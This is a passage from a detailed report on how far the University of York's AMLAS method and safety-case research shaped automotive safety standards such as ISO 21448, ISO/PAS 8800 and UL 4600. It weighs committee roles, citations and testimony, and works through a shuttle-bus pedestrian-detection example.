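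The paper doesn't report how many masked pedestrians the network missed, so the experiment doesn't establish that the network was unsafe. The number of images also limits how far a result can be extended, since even a perfect score on 383 independent images would give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.8%.

Burton and colleagues wrote that the industry had no consensus or standard on which combination of tests to use. They proposed that future standards use confidence arguments to justify particular tests. Burton later had a leading role in the work on ISO/PAS 8800, so this proposal is one of the clearest early links between York's research and an ISO document.

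In 2020 Gauerhof, Hawkins and other York researchers published a study of pedestrian detection at crossings. The study derived requirements for the model and its data from the vehicle's safety requirements, a method that AMLAS set out in general form a year later. York's John McDermid was one of three examiners of Gauerhof's doctoral dissertation at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2023).

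### The survey behind the AMLAS stages

The stages of AMLAS grew out of a May 2019 survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, in which Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) reviewed ways to produce evidence that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its use. Rob Ashmore worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and was a visiting fellow of York's programme, while Calinescu and Paterson were at York. The survey divides the lifecycle into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. AMLAS has the same four stages in the same order and adds scoping and requirements at the start.

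The survey also introduced the four data properties that AMLAS uses. Its example of irrelevant data is a set of German road signs for a car that will drive in the UK, and the AMLAS stop-sign example illustrates the same problem. By the survey's definitions, a thousand photos of stop signs and a thousand of give-way signs, all taken in sunshine, would be balanced but far from complete.

Ashmore and colleagues divided the inputs a model could receive into categories to judge whether the data were complete. They counted a fly on the camera lens as normal operation and a cracked lens as a failure elsewhere in the system, and said the data should cover both. This is close to the division between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, although the survey treats both cases as part of completeness. They also listed 11 unsolved problems in data management alone. One was how to measure whether data cover the operational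 domain, so a standard could require good coverage even though no one knew quite how to demonstrate it.

ISO published similar advice before York did. In January 2019, four months before the survey, it included an informative annex on training in ISO/PAS 21448. The annex warns that a system may learn coincidental patterns in its training data, and suggests testing it on a separately collected and labelled database. It also recommends looking for bias in the labelling and in the choice of vehicles, drivers, routes and driving conditions. If a later standard calls for separate test data or varied training data, its drafters could have taken the idea from this annex.

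ISO cites a 2017 paper by Koopman and Wagner for its warning about coincidental patterns. Philip Koopman, an American safety engineer, was later the main author of UL 4600. The bibliography contains no York work on safety cases or machine learning. However, it has only 11 entries, one of them a Wikipedia picture, so it can't be a full record of what the drafters had read.

### What TIGARS found missing in 2020

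York also part-funded TIGARS, a project on the assurance of autonomous road vehicles. The project was run by the British safety consultancy Adelard, three Japanese partners, and City, University of London. York's share of the funding came through its Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership with the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. The results appeared in February 2020 as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020).

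Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that developers couldn't rely on standards for machine-learning components. The project's review of standards, written while UL 4600 was out for ballot, identified four subjects that most needed new standards: how to test systems that use machine learning, the data these systems learn from, how they adapt, and human factors. The reviewers wanted this work to take priority over standards that merely restated general rules for AI. They also found three international committees duplicating work on risk management. They worried that new companies from the IT industry, which had no authoritative introduction to safety engineering, would concentrate on what they already did well.

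The project's tests show why testing was on the list. Engineers put a self-driving golf cart on rollers in a laboratory and placed a printed picture of a car in front of it. The picture was on a panel with a wide white border, and the detector often classified the whole panel as a bed. It also classified some nearby equipment as a fridge. These mistakes hadn't appeared in the simulator, where timing varied so much between runs that the engineers couldn't repeat a test exactly.

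A single false brake signal was also enough to stop the cart completely. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested waiting for several signals in a row, which has the same weakness as relying on several frames to detect a stop sign. Elsewhere in the project's results, they warn against assuming failures are independent.

A year later, AMLAS addressed two of the four subjects, data and testing, but did little to address adaptation. TIGARS may have encouraged York to work on data and testing, but York researchers had been working on both before the project reported.

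### A common tradition

The standards may resemble York's work simply because both draw on the same safety-case tradition. For example, the 2011 York paper by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues takes its definition of a safety case from a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence document. Fowler (2020), the technical author of the first edition of BSI's PAS 1881, gives nearly the same definition. Because the definition is older than both the York paper and PAS 1881, the similarity does not show that BSI borrowed from York. Fowler attributes the framework in PAS 1881 to existing safety standards and good practice, refined through trials of automated vehicles.

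Structured arguments have a similar history. Bloomfield and colleagues trace them to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed arguments as claims, evidence, and a "warrant" that connects the two. Adelard has its own notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence, and used it for TIGARS even though York helped fund the project. Adelard, but not York, also sat on the steering group for PAS 1881. ISO/IEC 15026-2 had covered assurance cases since 2011, so ISO's vehicle committees could have found the basic idea there.

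*Engineering Safe Machine Learning for Automated Driving Systems* (Frtunikj and Fürst, 2019) discussed the strict safety assessment that a learned driving function needs before it goes into series production. Frtunikj and Fürst presented the paper at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in Bristol in February 2019, three months before the Ashmore survey. Hawkins, Kelly and their Virginia colleagues had presented assurance claim points at an earlier symposium in the same series. People who attended these meetings could pick up each other's ideas without citing a paper.

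This common background can explain the standards' general features, but it explains much less about assurance claim points or the set of four data properties.

The Bosch papers also make it hard to separate York's influence from the industry's. Burton and Gauerhof were engineers in industry who used York's notation and published with York researchers. A committee member who first heard of confidence arguments from Burton in 2019 could reasonably have thought the idea came from Bosch, although Hawkins, Kelly and their Virginia colleagues had introduced it eight years earlier.

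## Committee roles, citations and testimony

While at Bosch, Simon Burton wrote with York researchers about confidence arguments. He later became head of the ISO working group on AI in road vehicles. In the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (July 2024), he describes himself as the group's convenor and as project lead for ISO/PAS 8800. By then he was also York's Chair of Systems Safety. He was already heading the ISO group while working for another employer, so his York post doesn't make ISO/PAS 8800 a York project.

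### Burton's posts while ISO drafted its AI standard

Burton received his doctorate from York in 2001 for work on verifying safety-critical software, according to Fraunhofer IKS, a Munich research institute that later employed him. He then spent most of two decades in the car industry, finally as Director of Vehicle Systems Safety at Bosch. Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton*, from around August 2023, dates his visiting professorship at York from 2019 and describes him as head of the ISO expert group.

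| Date | Burton's posts | York and ISO documents |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bosch; visiting professor at York | ISO/PAS 21448; the York and Bosch paper on confidence arguments |
| September 2020 | Moves to Fraunhofer IKS; still visiting professor at York | AMLAS follows in February 2021 |
| Around August 2023 | Fraunhofer IKS; heads the ISO group | ISO/PAS 8800 in development |
| July 2024 | Chair at York; convenor and project lead at ISO | Late draft of ISO/PAS 8800 in August, publication in December |

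York therefore employed Burton at the end of the drafting, and Fraunhofer employed him for at least part of the time before. He held a York title throughout, so a list of ISO experts by employer would understate his connection with York.

He was also one of 20 fellows of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. In the University of York's *Shaping the problems that need solving to enable the safe introduction*, he recalls that John McDermid suggested the fellowship, which let him spend time working with colleagues in York. He thought that several industries had reached the limits of their ways of thinking about safety and that their structures had become "calcified", particularly in the language of their standards. York's programme could disrupt this because it looked at autonomy in general rather than at one industry. He says people would have seen him as "a lone voice" without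 the programme, which let researchers test an idea together and then have enough people behind it to act on it. He expected the next phase to be about putting these ideas into practice.

The account is good evidence that York affected Burton's thinking and that he wanted research like York's to change standards. It's weaker evidence about ISO/PAS 8800, because he doesn't mention it or AMLAS, which he didn't co-write. York published the account to promote its programme, so it was unlikely to include anything Burton found unhelpful.

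Burton also had his own ideas. He had already described a detector's specification as a contract in 2017, when he was at Bosch, and he calls his field "safety assurance under uncertainty". In the 2024 profile, he lists the remaining uncertainty in a safety argument among his research questions and suggests studying it with belief theory and statistics. Engineers using AMLAS are expected to justify their confidence, but the method doesn't include a way to calculate it. If ISO/PAS 8800 treats uncertainty in more depth than AMLAS, Burton's own research is a more likely source than York's method.

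A convenor who also leads the project probably has more say over a document than any other member of the group, but still needs consensus. Showing that Burton brought AMLAS into the text would require more specific evidence, such as a comment on a draft.

### Other routes from York to the committees

The University of York made the case for its own influence in *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, a submission to the Research Excellence Framework, which British funding bodies use to grade university research and distribute money. Universities choose their best examples, so the submission is advocacy, although York had to list supporting sources. It covers effects up to December 2020, two months before AMLAS came out, so it concerns York's earlier work on safety cases.

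Tim Kelly, who had developed argument patterns at York, has the clearest committee role in the submission. The British committee working on ISO 26262 invited him to join specifically to draft the material on safety cases in Part 10. Part 10 is a guideline, so he contributed explanation rather than requirements. He left York in June 2019, before AMLAS existed.

The University of York is much less specific about ISO 21448. It says that it contributed to the work on the safety of the intended functionality and that its research influenced the standard, but it doesn't name a contributor, a meeting or a clause. Elsewhere in the same submission, it names McDermid as lead author of Defence Standard 00-056 and identifies the York principles on which that standard rests. The vaguer wording for ISO 21448 suggests that nobody from York had a comparable role in drafting it.

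York doesn't mention UL 4600, although the first edition came out in time to be included. York was collecting examples of its influence, so it probably would have included a seat on UL's panel if it had one, but UL's membership list would be better evidence. York also doesn't name any of BSI's specifications for automated vehicles, and it had no seat on the steering group for PAS 1881.

Richard Hawkins, the lead author of the AMLAS guidance, would be an obvious person to bring the method to the British committee that follows ISO's work, but it is unclear whether he sits on it. The University of York's *From research to practice* describes his research post and his earlier jobs as a software safety engineer at BAE Systems and a safety adviser in the nuclear industry, but doesn't mention a standards committee. If he is a member, he can comment on drafts and help form the British position, which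 is one of many that ISO has to consider.

Another York fellow, Roger Rivett, has a documented link to ISO. The University of York's *Publications* identifies him as a Programme Fellow. The introduction to his interview *"Getting cross-department cooperation is critical." Functional Safety at Jaguar Land Rover* (2015) described him as a long-time member of the international ISO 26262 committee. He was then a functional safety specialist at Jaguar Land Rover. He also co-wrote a 2013 paper with York's Ibrahim Habli and others on the role of safety cases in ISO 26262. This evidence connects him to ISO 26262, but not to ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800.

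York's ideas could also have reached committee members who never met anyone from York. The university and Jaguar Land Rover were founding members of a working group on safety cases at the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, a British body that writes guidelines for vehicle software. The group published its guidelines on automotive safety arguments in September 2019. York also says that the German research project PEGASUS adopted York's approach to safety arguments and that Uber used GSN for its self-driving cars. Between 2013 and 2020, the university taught short courses to 666 people from 111 organisations and separately trained 100 people in-house at Jaguar Land Rover. An engineer who had taken one of these courses might propose a safety case at an ISO meeting without thinking of it as York's idea. Such influence would be very hard to trace, and it would mostly concern safety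 cases in general rather than AMLAS.

### Who vouches for York

York supports its automotive claims with four letters. It gives the writers' job titles but not their names:

- the Director of Vehicle Systems Safety at Bosch
- the Director of Sectors at BSI
- a retired functional safety specialist from Jaguar Land Rover
- the chief engineer for functional safety at HORIBA MIRA, a company that carries out independent safety assessments

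York supports its claim about ISO 21448 with the letter from Bosch, where Burton was Director of Vehicle Systems Safety until he left for Fraunhofer in September 2020. York doesn't date the letter, so Burton or his successor may have written it. If Burton wrote it, this evidence of York's influence comes from a York graduate, visiting professor and co-author. Rivett had the same job title at Jaguar Land Rover as the writer of the third letter, so that letter may also come from someone with close ties to York.

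Letter writers who had worked with York were better placed than most to notice its influence, but they may also have overestimated it, because they saw York's contributions at first hand and other people's only on paper. The few words York quotes from the Bosch letter describe how Bosch used safety-case work to set conditions for releasing its own systems. They show that a large supplier found the work useful, but they don't concern the text of an ISO standard.

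The letter from HORIBA MIRA is probably the most useful of the four here, because York cites it as evidence of the university's contribution to ISO's work on the safety of the intended functionality, and nothing in the submission suggests that its writer held a post at York. But York doesn't quote the letter on this point, and the bibliography of ISO/PAS 21448 doesn't provide evidence of the contribution either. The evidence for York's part in that document therefore comes from letters that outsiders know mainly through York's summary.

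A 2022 evaluation of the York programme's impact used survey data from a sample and 13 case studies prepared by two hired evaluators. Case studies can trace how research reached the people who used it, but not how often this happens, especially if the evaluators chose successful examples. A survey has a similar problem if people who found the research useful were more likely to reply.

The evaluation includes Bosch's account of reviewing AMLAS. This is more relevant than the earlier letter because it concerns the method itself, not York's work in general. But it doesn't establish that AMLAS changed Bosch's practice, and Bosch's comments could instead have changed AMLAS. Hawkins says York does all its autonomy research in close collaboration with industry and regulators, so each side must take ideas from the other.

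The evaluation also includes the caveat that effects on standards come slowly. That is a reasonable defence, given that ISO/PAS 8800 wasn't published until December 2024. But that date also means a 2022 evaluation can't be evidence of how AMLAS affected the finished document.

### Documents that acknowledge AMLAS

The strongest acknowledgement of AMLAS is in healthcare, where England's National Health Service (NHS) has published supplementary guidance for applying the method. The guidance names AMLAS in its title and depends on it, so readers don't have to infer a connection from similar wording.

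Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) examined whether AMLAS, a method designed for autonomous systems, suited medicine. They carried out their *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* for NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT, together with two health technology companies. They explain that regulators had devised their frameworks for traditional software, the same problem that Salay and colleagues had found in ISO 26262. York was closely involved in the review. Shakir Laher worked at NHS Digital but also had a York affiliation, and his co-author Habli had helped to write AMLAS. York had also trained 300 NHS Digital staff by the end of 2020.

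Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that funded York's programme, reported that the draft of BSI's healthcare standard, BS 30440, referred to AMLAS and to a white paper on human factors (how people work with a system) that came partly out of the programme. There is little reason to doubt the report because a citation is easy to check, although the Foundation has an interest in showing that its money had an effect and describes work with standards bodies as a priority.

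The Foundation was describing the draft, which BSI's *BS 30440 Validation framework for the use of AI within healthcare* (2022) dates to 27 September 2022. BSI withdrew the draft in July 2023. BSI's public description of the final version, *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023), mentions "a wide body of literature" without singling out any source.

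AMLAS's influence on BS 30440 is harder to judge. Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues (2023), in *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare*, explain that the standard brings together guidance scattered across hundreds of documents. A developer has to provide evidence for 18 criteria across five phases (inception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring), and an external auditor decides whether the product meets them. The criteria cover much more than safety, including fairness and carbon emissions. Sujan and colleagues' overview of the standard doesn't cite AMLAS or describe a safety case.

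Laher or Mark Sujan could have brought AMLAS to the panel's attention. Sujan and colleagues thank Laher as one of 25 experts who developed the standard, and Sujan had funding from York's programme. Human factors run through all five phases of BS 30440, while AMLAS may have been one useful reference among many. York's programme quite possibly had more effect on the standard through the human factors paper than through AMLAS.

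A scientist at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) says that AMLAS had some influence on *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short introductory guide that Dstl calls a "biscuit book". The guide doesn't cite AMLAS, so a search for citations alone would miss the connection. The scientist doesn't say how much influence AMLAS had or which passages it affected.

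The text of Dstl's book doesn't show whether it drew on AMLAS. Dstl explains that training data partly express a system's requirements, and that a safety case should cover how people collected and labelled the data. It recommends keeping test data separate from training data and running as many tests as possible on the system's operational hardware. AMLAS contains similar advice, but the book is organised by what needs assurance, such as data, algorithms and computing hardware, rather than by AMLAS's six stages. Dstl scientist Rob Ashmore had also co-written the 2019 survey that gave AMLAS four of its stages, so the book and AMLAS may resemble each other partly because York had learned from Dstl.

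The claim about vehicles is the weakest of the four. Paterson and colleagues at York state in a 2025 paper that AMLAS has "supported" policy and industry guidance in defence, healthcare and automotive. They refer to the Dstl book for defence, the NHS guidance for healthcare and a committee draft of ISO/PAS 8800 for automotive. The NHS guidance was written specifically for AMLAS, and a scientist says AMLAS influenced the Dstl book to some extent, but Paterson and colleagues give no details of how it supported the ISO draft.

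The article cites a catalogue entry for the ISO draft, not a clause or an annex. It later describes ISO/PAS 8800 as ongoing work that "is considering" how to verify machine-learning components, although the manuscript is from June 2025, six months after ISO published the document. That sentence may be left over from an earlier draft. The article doesn't say what AMLAS contributed to the final text, and Burton, who was in the best position to know, isn't one of its authors.

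## ISO 21448 and safety judged by driving scenarios

The University of York says its research influenced ISO 21448 but doesn't name a clause or a contributor, so most of the evidence has to come from the standard itself. ISO 21448 uses scenarios, short sequences of events in traffic, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb as a bus pulls away. It covers what the whole vehicle does in each scenario, whatever technology the vehicle uses, whereas AMLAS covers one trained model.

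### Known and unknown scenarios

In the first version of the document, ISO (2019) sorts scenarios by whether the vehicle handles them safely and whether its developers know about them:

- Known and safe: the shuttle stops for a pedestrian in daylight, and tests have confirmed it.
- Known and hazardous: the developers have found that low sun blinds the camera.
- Unknown and hazardous: something defeats the sensors, and nobody has noticed yet.
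- Unknown and safe: the shuttle would cope, but nobody has checked. ISO includes this group only for completeness.

Developers try to shrink both groups of hazardous scenarios. They search for unknown ones, which become known once found, and they change the design or restrict the vehicle's use until it handles the known ones safely. They can't expect to empty either group, so they finish by arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

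"Known" describes what the developers know, not what the model has seen. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs unlike the training data as an example of unknown hazards, but developers may know about some of these inputs, for example if they know that their training images include no wheelchair users. They may also not notice that a model fails on a kind of image that was common in training.

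### A dark coat at dusk

Suppose the operator of the shuttle bus wants to extend its service into the evening. The shuttle has a camera with a trained pedestrian detector, and ultrasonic sensors in the bumper that detect objects within a few metres. At dusk, a passenger in a long, dark woollen coat gets off and walks round the front of the bus.

Engineers first write a specification covering what the shuttle should do, its sensors and its known limitations. They then identify hazards by considering what the shuttle could do wrong, leaving the causes for later. Here the hazardous event is the shuttle moving off with someone in its path. The engineers could stop at this point if nobody would be hurt, or if the people involved could generally avoid the harm. They continue because an elderly passenger may not be able to step aside in time.

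The engineers set an acceptance criterion, for example at most one such event per million departures. Under ISO 26262, they would assign a grade from A to D instead.

Next they look for triggering conditions, which are the circumstances that expose a weakness. ISO suggests two approaches. Engineers can start from the surroundings, combining factors from a table, such as weather, time of day and other road users. The table includes fog, evening and a "peculiar vehicle", but not clothing, and ISO warns that it isn't comprehensive. Engineers can also start from the known limits of each component. Ultrasonic sensors need an echo, and thick wool absorbs sound. ISO lists a heavy woollen coat as something that can affect these sensors, so the second approach would probably find the problem.

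In the terms of ISO (2022), the coat at dusk is the triggering condition. It activates one functional insufficiency in the pedestrian detector, which can't separate a dark coat from a dark road, and another in the ultrasonic sensors. Neither detects the passenger, so the shuttle moves off. This is a "multiple-point" functional insufficiency, because the harm requires both weaknesses. The same coat defeats both types of sensor, although using two different types is usually better than using two cameras.

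The engineers then have to decide whether they can accept this under ISO's 2019 guidance, which sets two conditions. The probability of a hazardous event must be below the target, and there must be no scenario in which the vehicle systematically behaves unacceptably. Suppose someone is in front of the shuttle at one departure in 1,000. The shuttle can then fail to detect one person in 1,000 and still meet the target of one event per million departures. If one person in 2,000 wears such a coat at dusk, and the shuttle fails to detect all of them but nobody else, it meets the first condition. It still fails the second, because it would drive at every person dressed that way at dusk.

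The requirements in the AMLAS stop-sign example include no such condition, but the 2019 document gives it only as guidance. ISO made only the objectives of each clause normative, so a developer could conform by arguing that some other test met those objectives.

The shuttle needs a change, and ISO lists several kinds. The engineers could improve the detector or add a different type of sensor, such as radar. They could also restrict the function by ending the service at sunset, or hand control to an attendant after dark. They then update the specification and repeat the analysis, since radar has its own weaknesses. In BSI's *Safety as Standard* (2020), Edith Holland of the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA describes a car that brakes on a motorway slip road because its radar mistakes a metal road sign for an obstacle.

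### The risk from scenarios nobody has found

Even after the shuttle passes its tests with dark coats, the engineers need an argument about the hazards they haven't thought of. They can drive it in ordinary traffic and count the failures. To be 95% confident of fewer than one failure per million departures, they would need about three million departures without one. A shuttle that makes 400 departures a day would take around 20 years to reach that number.

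ISO 21448 lets engineers reduce this effort by considering how often people are exposed to the hazard. Someone is in front of the shuttle at only one departure in 1,000, so the engineers could instead stage 3,000 encounters with pedestrians in a few weeks. Staged encounters are good evidence about known scenarios. But they include only the pedestrians that somebody thought of staging, so they can't replace ordinary traffic as a way of finding unknown scenarios.

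The acceptance criterion is also hard to justify. ISO's 2019 text suggests starting from accident statistics or from similar systems already on the road. It also mentions the principles that a new system should be at least as good overall as existing ones and that developers should reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives an automatic emergency braking example in which developers use the rate of rear-end collisions without the system to work out how many kilometres of data they need. This method works for a familiar type of accident with good statistics, but it is less helpful for a new kind of vehicle.

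In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) criticise the 2022 edition for giving no guidance on setting a quantitative criterion for whether few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. They argue that some will always remain in a complex system, and that those involving combinations of circumstances may be impossible to predict. They want vehicles that can withstand surprises, in addition to an argument that surprises are rare. The shuttle, for example, might creep forward for the first metre and stop at the slightest contact, whatever the sensors report.

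ISO added one safeguard in 2022, a clause on monitoring vehicles after release. Holland had explained two years earlier that safety work has to continue while vehicles are in use because developers can't foresee every scenario. If a shuttle brushes against someone carrying a large mirror, for example, that scenario becomes a known hazard and the engineers return to the analysis.

### From Annex G to Annex D.2

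The 2019 document has two pages on machine learning, in Annex G. ISO advises developers to use separate test data and varied training data, and suggests treating parts of the training process as software tools. ISO 26262 already has rules for tools that could introduce an error into a product or fail to detect one, and a developer could base an argument on those rules. ISO also recommends working out how each step of the training process could go wrong. When labelling images, for example, someone might overlook a dark figure at dusk, and the model would then learn to ignore such figures.

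In the 2022 edition, the guidance is in section D.2, "Implications for machine learning", of an informative annex. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists D.2 as the part of the standard that deals with AI. In the draft that ISO (2021) sent out for a vote, the section takes up about six of more than 170 pages.

The works ISO cites give some idea of what D.2 covers. The bibliography appears to follow the order of the text, and six entries on machine learning and autonomous-vehicle safety come between those on driving policy and those on communication between vehicles. Two are about measuring a model's uncertainty, and two about explaining its output. Another is the Koopman and Wagner paper that ISO had cited in 2019. The last is about "Clever Hans" models, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. A detector that recognises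 pedestrians by the zebra crossing beneath them would be one such model. D.2 therefore probably continues Annex G's warning about coincidental patterns and adds material on uncertainty and explanation.

The table compares the three versions. York published AMLAS in February 2021, after ISO had sent out the draft.

| Feature | 2019 specification | January 2021 draft | June 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
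| Guidance on machine learning | Annex G, two pages | D.2, about six pages | D.2 |
| Safety arguments in GSN | No section on them | Examples in Annex A, about 19 pages | York's GSN paper in the bibliography |
| Work products listed for each main clause | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clause on monitoring after release | No | Yes | Yes |

In 2022, after the draft, ISO made at least one relevant change by adding the row on AI-based algorithms to the introduction's table of hazards and standards. The row makes it clearer that ISO 21448 covers a trained detector, but it doesn't specify how to build one.

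### The same coat under AMLAS

If the engineers decide to improve the detector, ISO 21448 gives little detail on how. "Algorithmic improvements" is one item in the 2019 list of measures. Under AMLAS, which is much more specific, the engineers would write a robustness requirement that includes long, dark clothing and low light, and a data requirement for images that combine the two. The documents from each later stage would support particular claims in the safety case, so an assessor could trace the claim that the detector recognises dark coats back to the images and the reasons for choosing them.

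But AMLAS wouldn't reveal the problem with the ultrasonic sensors, which are outside the machine-learning component. AMLAS takes the component's safety requirements as given, and the verification team judges the model against them. ISO 21448 includes a search for hazards that nobody has written a requirement for, and the search continues on the road.

The two methods also share three important features: they judge safety in a stated context, send engineers back to earlier steps when something fails, and accept that some risk will remain. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, who had no part in writing AMLAS, also describe both processes as iterative in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). ISO didn't get these features from AMLAS, because all three were already in its 2019 document, two years before AMLAS. They are also common in safety engineering generally.

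If anything, ideas may have moved from ISO to York, since people at Bosch who later co-wrote papers with York were already using ISO's unfinished work in 2017. One of them, Simon Burton, started from ISO 21448's definition of safety in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022).

### The case for York's influence on the 2022 edition

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the best evidence of York's influence. The 2021 draft has about 19 pages of examples that use GSN to structure a safety argument, roughly three times as many as on machine learning. The published bibliography includes *The Goal Structuring Notation*, by Tim Kelly and Rob Weaver, which is hosted on York's website and was not in the 2019 bibliography. ISO therefore adopted York's notation between 2019 and January 2021, although only in informative examples.

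The evidence for AMLAS is much weaker. The draft already had its section on machine learning when the vote opened on 20 January 2021. Voting closed on 14 April, so a national committee could have read AMLAS and suggested changes, and ISO had another year to make them. But AMLAS isn't among the 50 of 57 bibliography entries shown in ISO's public preview, and none of the seven missing entries is in the machine-learning group. Some of the entries shown date from 2021, so the drafters were still adding or updating references after AMLAS came out. The contents of the 2022 edition also don't include anything like AMLAS's chain of documents for a single model.

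York's researchers don't claim to have influenced ISO 21448. Paterson and colleagues mention it only as a standard to use alongside AMLAS. Burton's position at ISO adds little evidence of influence, because the 2021 draft lists Working Group 8, not the group he led, as responsible for the standard.

Holland's account is useful because she was chief engineer for functional safety at HORIBA MIRA, which helped to develop the standard. She may also have written one of the letters that York cites as evidence of its contribution, since the letter's writer had the same job title. Her article for BSI describes the 2019 document and its revision at some length without mentioning York, but she wrote it to promote standards to industry and had little reason to discuss where the ideas came from.

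By this report's definitions, ISO 21448 adopted GSN and left out the AMLAS stages and their documents, and the three shared features count as matches. Nothing on record suggests that the committee considered AMLAS and rejected it.

### Why ISO left the details to others

Most published explanations for ISO 21448's brief treatment of machine learning are indirect. Holland wrote in 2020 that technologies such as deep learning would require additional guidance and continuous updates to existing standards, so she evidently didn't expect the revision of ISO 21448 to settle the matter. Borg and colleagues write that a standard of this kind sets high-level requirements, while each company works out how to collect the evidence and argue that it's sufficient.

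ISO gave a more direct reason in 2024, though for a different document. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) quotes ISO's statement that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the risk from an AI system acceptably low. If that was true in 2024, it was probably also true when ISO was revising ISO 21448. A separate project on AI would have been another reason to keep D.2 short, but that is an inference from the timing.

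York advises using the two methods together. Paterson and colleagues write that AMLAS "has to be combined with" guidance on the wider system, such as ISO 21448 or York's SACE. When York released SACE, Richard Hawkins described it in the University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* as sitting above AMLAS, with the model's safety case fitting into the system's. ISO 21448 can also sit above AMLAS. For the shuttle, engineers following ISO 21448 would identify the dark coat as a hazard and set a requirement for the pedestrian detector. They would use AMLAS to turn that requirement into data, tests and an argument. If the tests showed that the detector also missed people under dark umbrellas, the engineers would add that to the list of known hazardous scenarios and reconsider the design of the whole vehicle.

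## UL 4600 and the safety case for a whole vehicle

UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and everything it depends on, and it lists topics that the developer has to consider. It is meant to catch omissions such as a overlooked supplier, which engineers who concentrate on sensors and models can easily miss. Suppose the shuttle's engineers have followed ISO 21448 and AMLAS and have good evidence that its detectors work. If the company that maintains the shuttle's map of junctions then goes out of business, they could still fail to notice that the map is months out of date.

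Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* dates the start of UL 4600 to a UL event in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. After Mike Wagner, chief executive of the American safety company Edge Case Research, gave a talk there, UL's Deborah Prince approached him about writing a standard. Philip Koopman, Edge Case's chief technology officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the main technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts approved the text after hundreds of comments, and UL published it on 1 April 2020.

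### What the safety case has to cover

UL calls the subject of the safety case the "item". In the scope of the third edition, UL (2023) explains that the item can include infrastructure, services and support processes, such as a cloud-based route planner. The shuttle's item would therefore include its map and the people who update the map. The safety case must also cover the item's whole life, from collecting design data to retirement.

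The examples in the scope go beyond ordinary traffic. In one, a vehicle is the first to park in a farm field with cows, hay bales and no lane markings. In another, injured people outside a burning building call self-driving taxis to take them to hospital. The vehicle doesn't have to provide full service in these situations, and its developer can exclude them from the operational design domain (ODD), but must then argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk.

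In UL's example, a developer may exclude snow from the ODD, but unforecast snow can still fall during a journey. The safety case might argue that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane and that such stops will be too rare to matter. If each of 500 shuttles made two such stops a year, and one stop in 10,000 led to an injury, the fleet would cause one injury every ten years.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and doesn't require any particular technology. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that an item is "safe" under UL 4600 if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case. The people who write the safety case therefore decide what "safe" means, and have to defend that decision.

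UL 4600 doesn't cover how well a human can supervise the vehicle or take over from it. For example, if designers intend a car to give its driver ten seconds' warning, the standard covers the car's failure to give that much warning but not whether ten seconds is enough. Developers of cars that share the driving with a human therefore need other guidance for part of the safety case.

### How the prompts work

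Most of the first edition's 281 pages are a list of clauses, each containing a requirement followed by "prompt elements" that the developer should consider when arguing that the vehicle meets it. Mobility Engineering gives the examples of lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre marks on a newly laid black road. The prompts have four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended.

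*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that one of UL 4600's highly recommended prompts is to add up the risks for the whole item. A vehicle could have 1,000 separate hazards that each cause one death per billion miles. Each risk might look tolerable alone, but together they would cause one death per million miles.

Developers have to consider every prompt, but they don't have to build a feature for each one. A shuttle with no trailer, for example, doesn't need a long argument about trailers. The lists aren't exhaustive, and UL expects design teams to add whatever is relevant to their own vehicle and ODD. If the shuttle's route passes a school where children play football next to the road, the team has to add that even if no prompt covers it.

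### Perception and machine learning

In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, UL described UL 4600's approach as a recognition of the challenge machine learning creates for product safety. The detailed requirements are in Section 8, on autonomy functions. UL (2019) released the December 2019 voting draft for free personal use, and the vast majority of its content is identical to the first edition.

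*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the same draft and found separate clauses on sensing, perception and machine learning. The draft doesn't prescribe particular tests. A developer who claims that perception works acceptably must report at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, and may add "other relevant metrics".

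These two figures correspond to SR1 and SR2 in the AMLAS stop-sign example, but the developer has more freedom to choose limits and define the rates. An average per frame would still hide repeated misses of the same sign, so the developer also needs a rate per sign.

The clause on machine learning covers training data, robustness and changes to the model. The published scope gives a fuller idea of what these subjects involve for a vehicle:

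- For training data, UL requires developers to consider the effects of inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or biased data. Test data and reports from vehicles in service are included.
- Robustness involves sensors that provide misleading data, as well as unfamiliar surroundings. Simulations may also be inaccurate, so a detector that copes with simulated rain might still fail in real rain.
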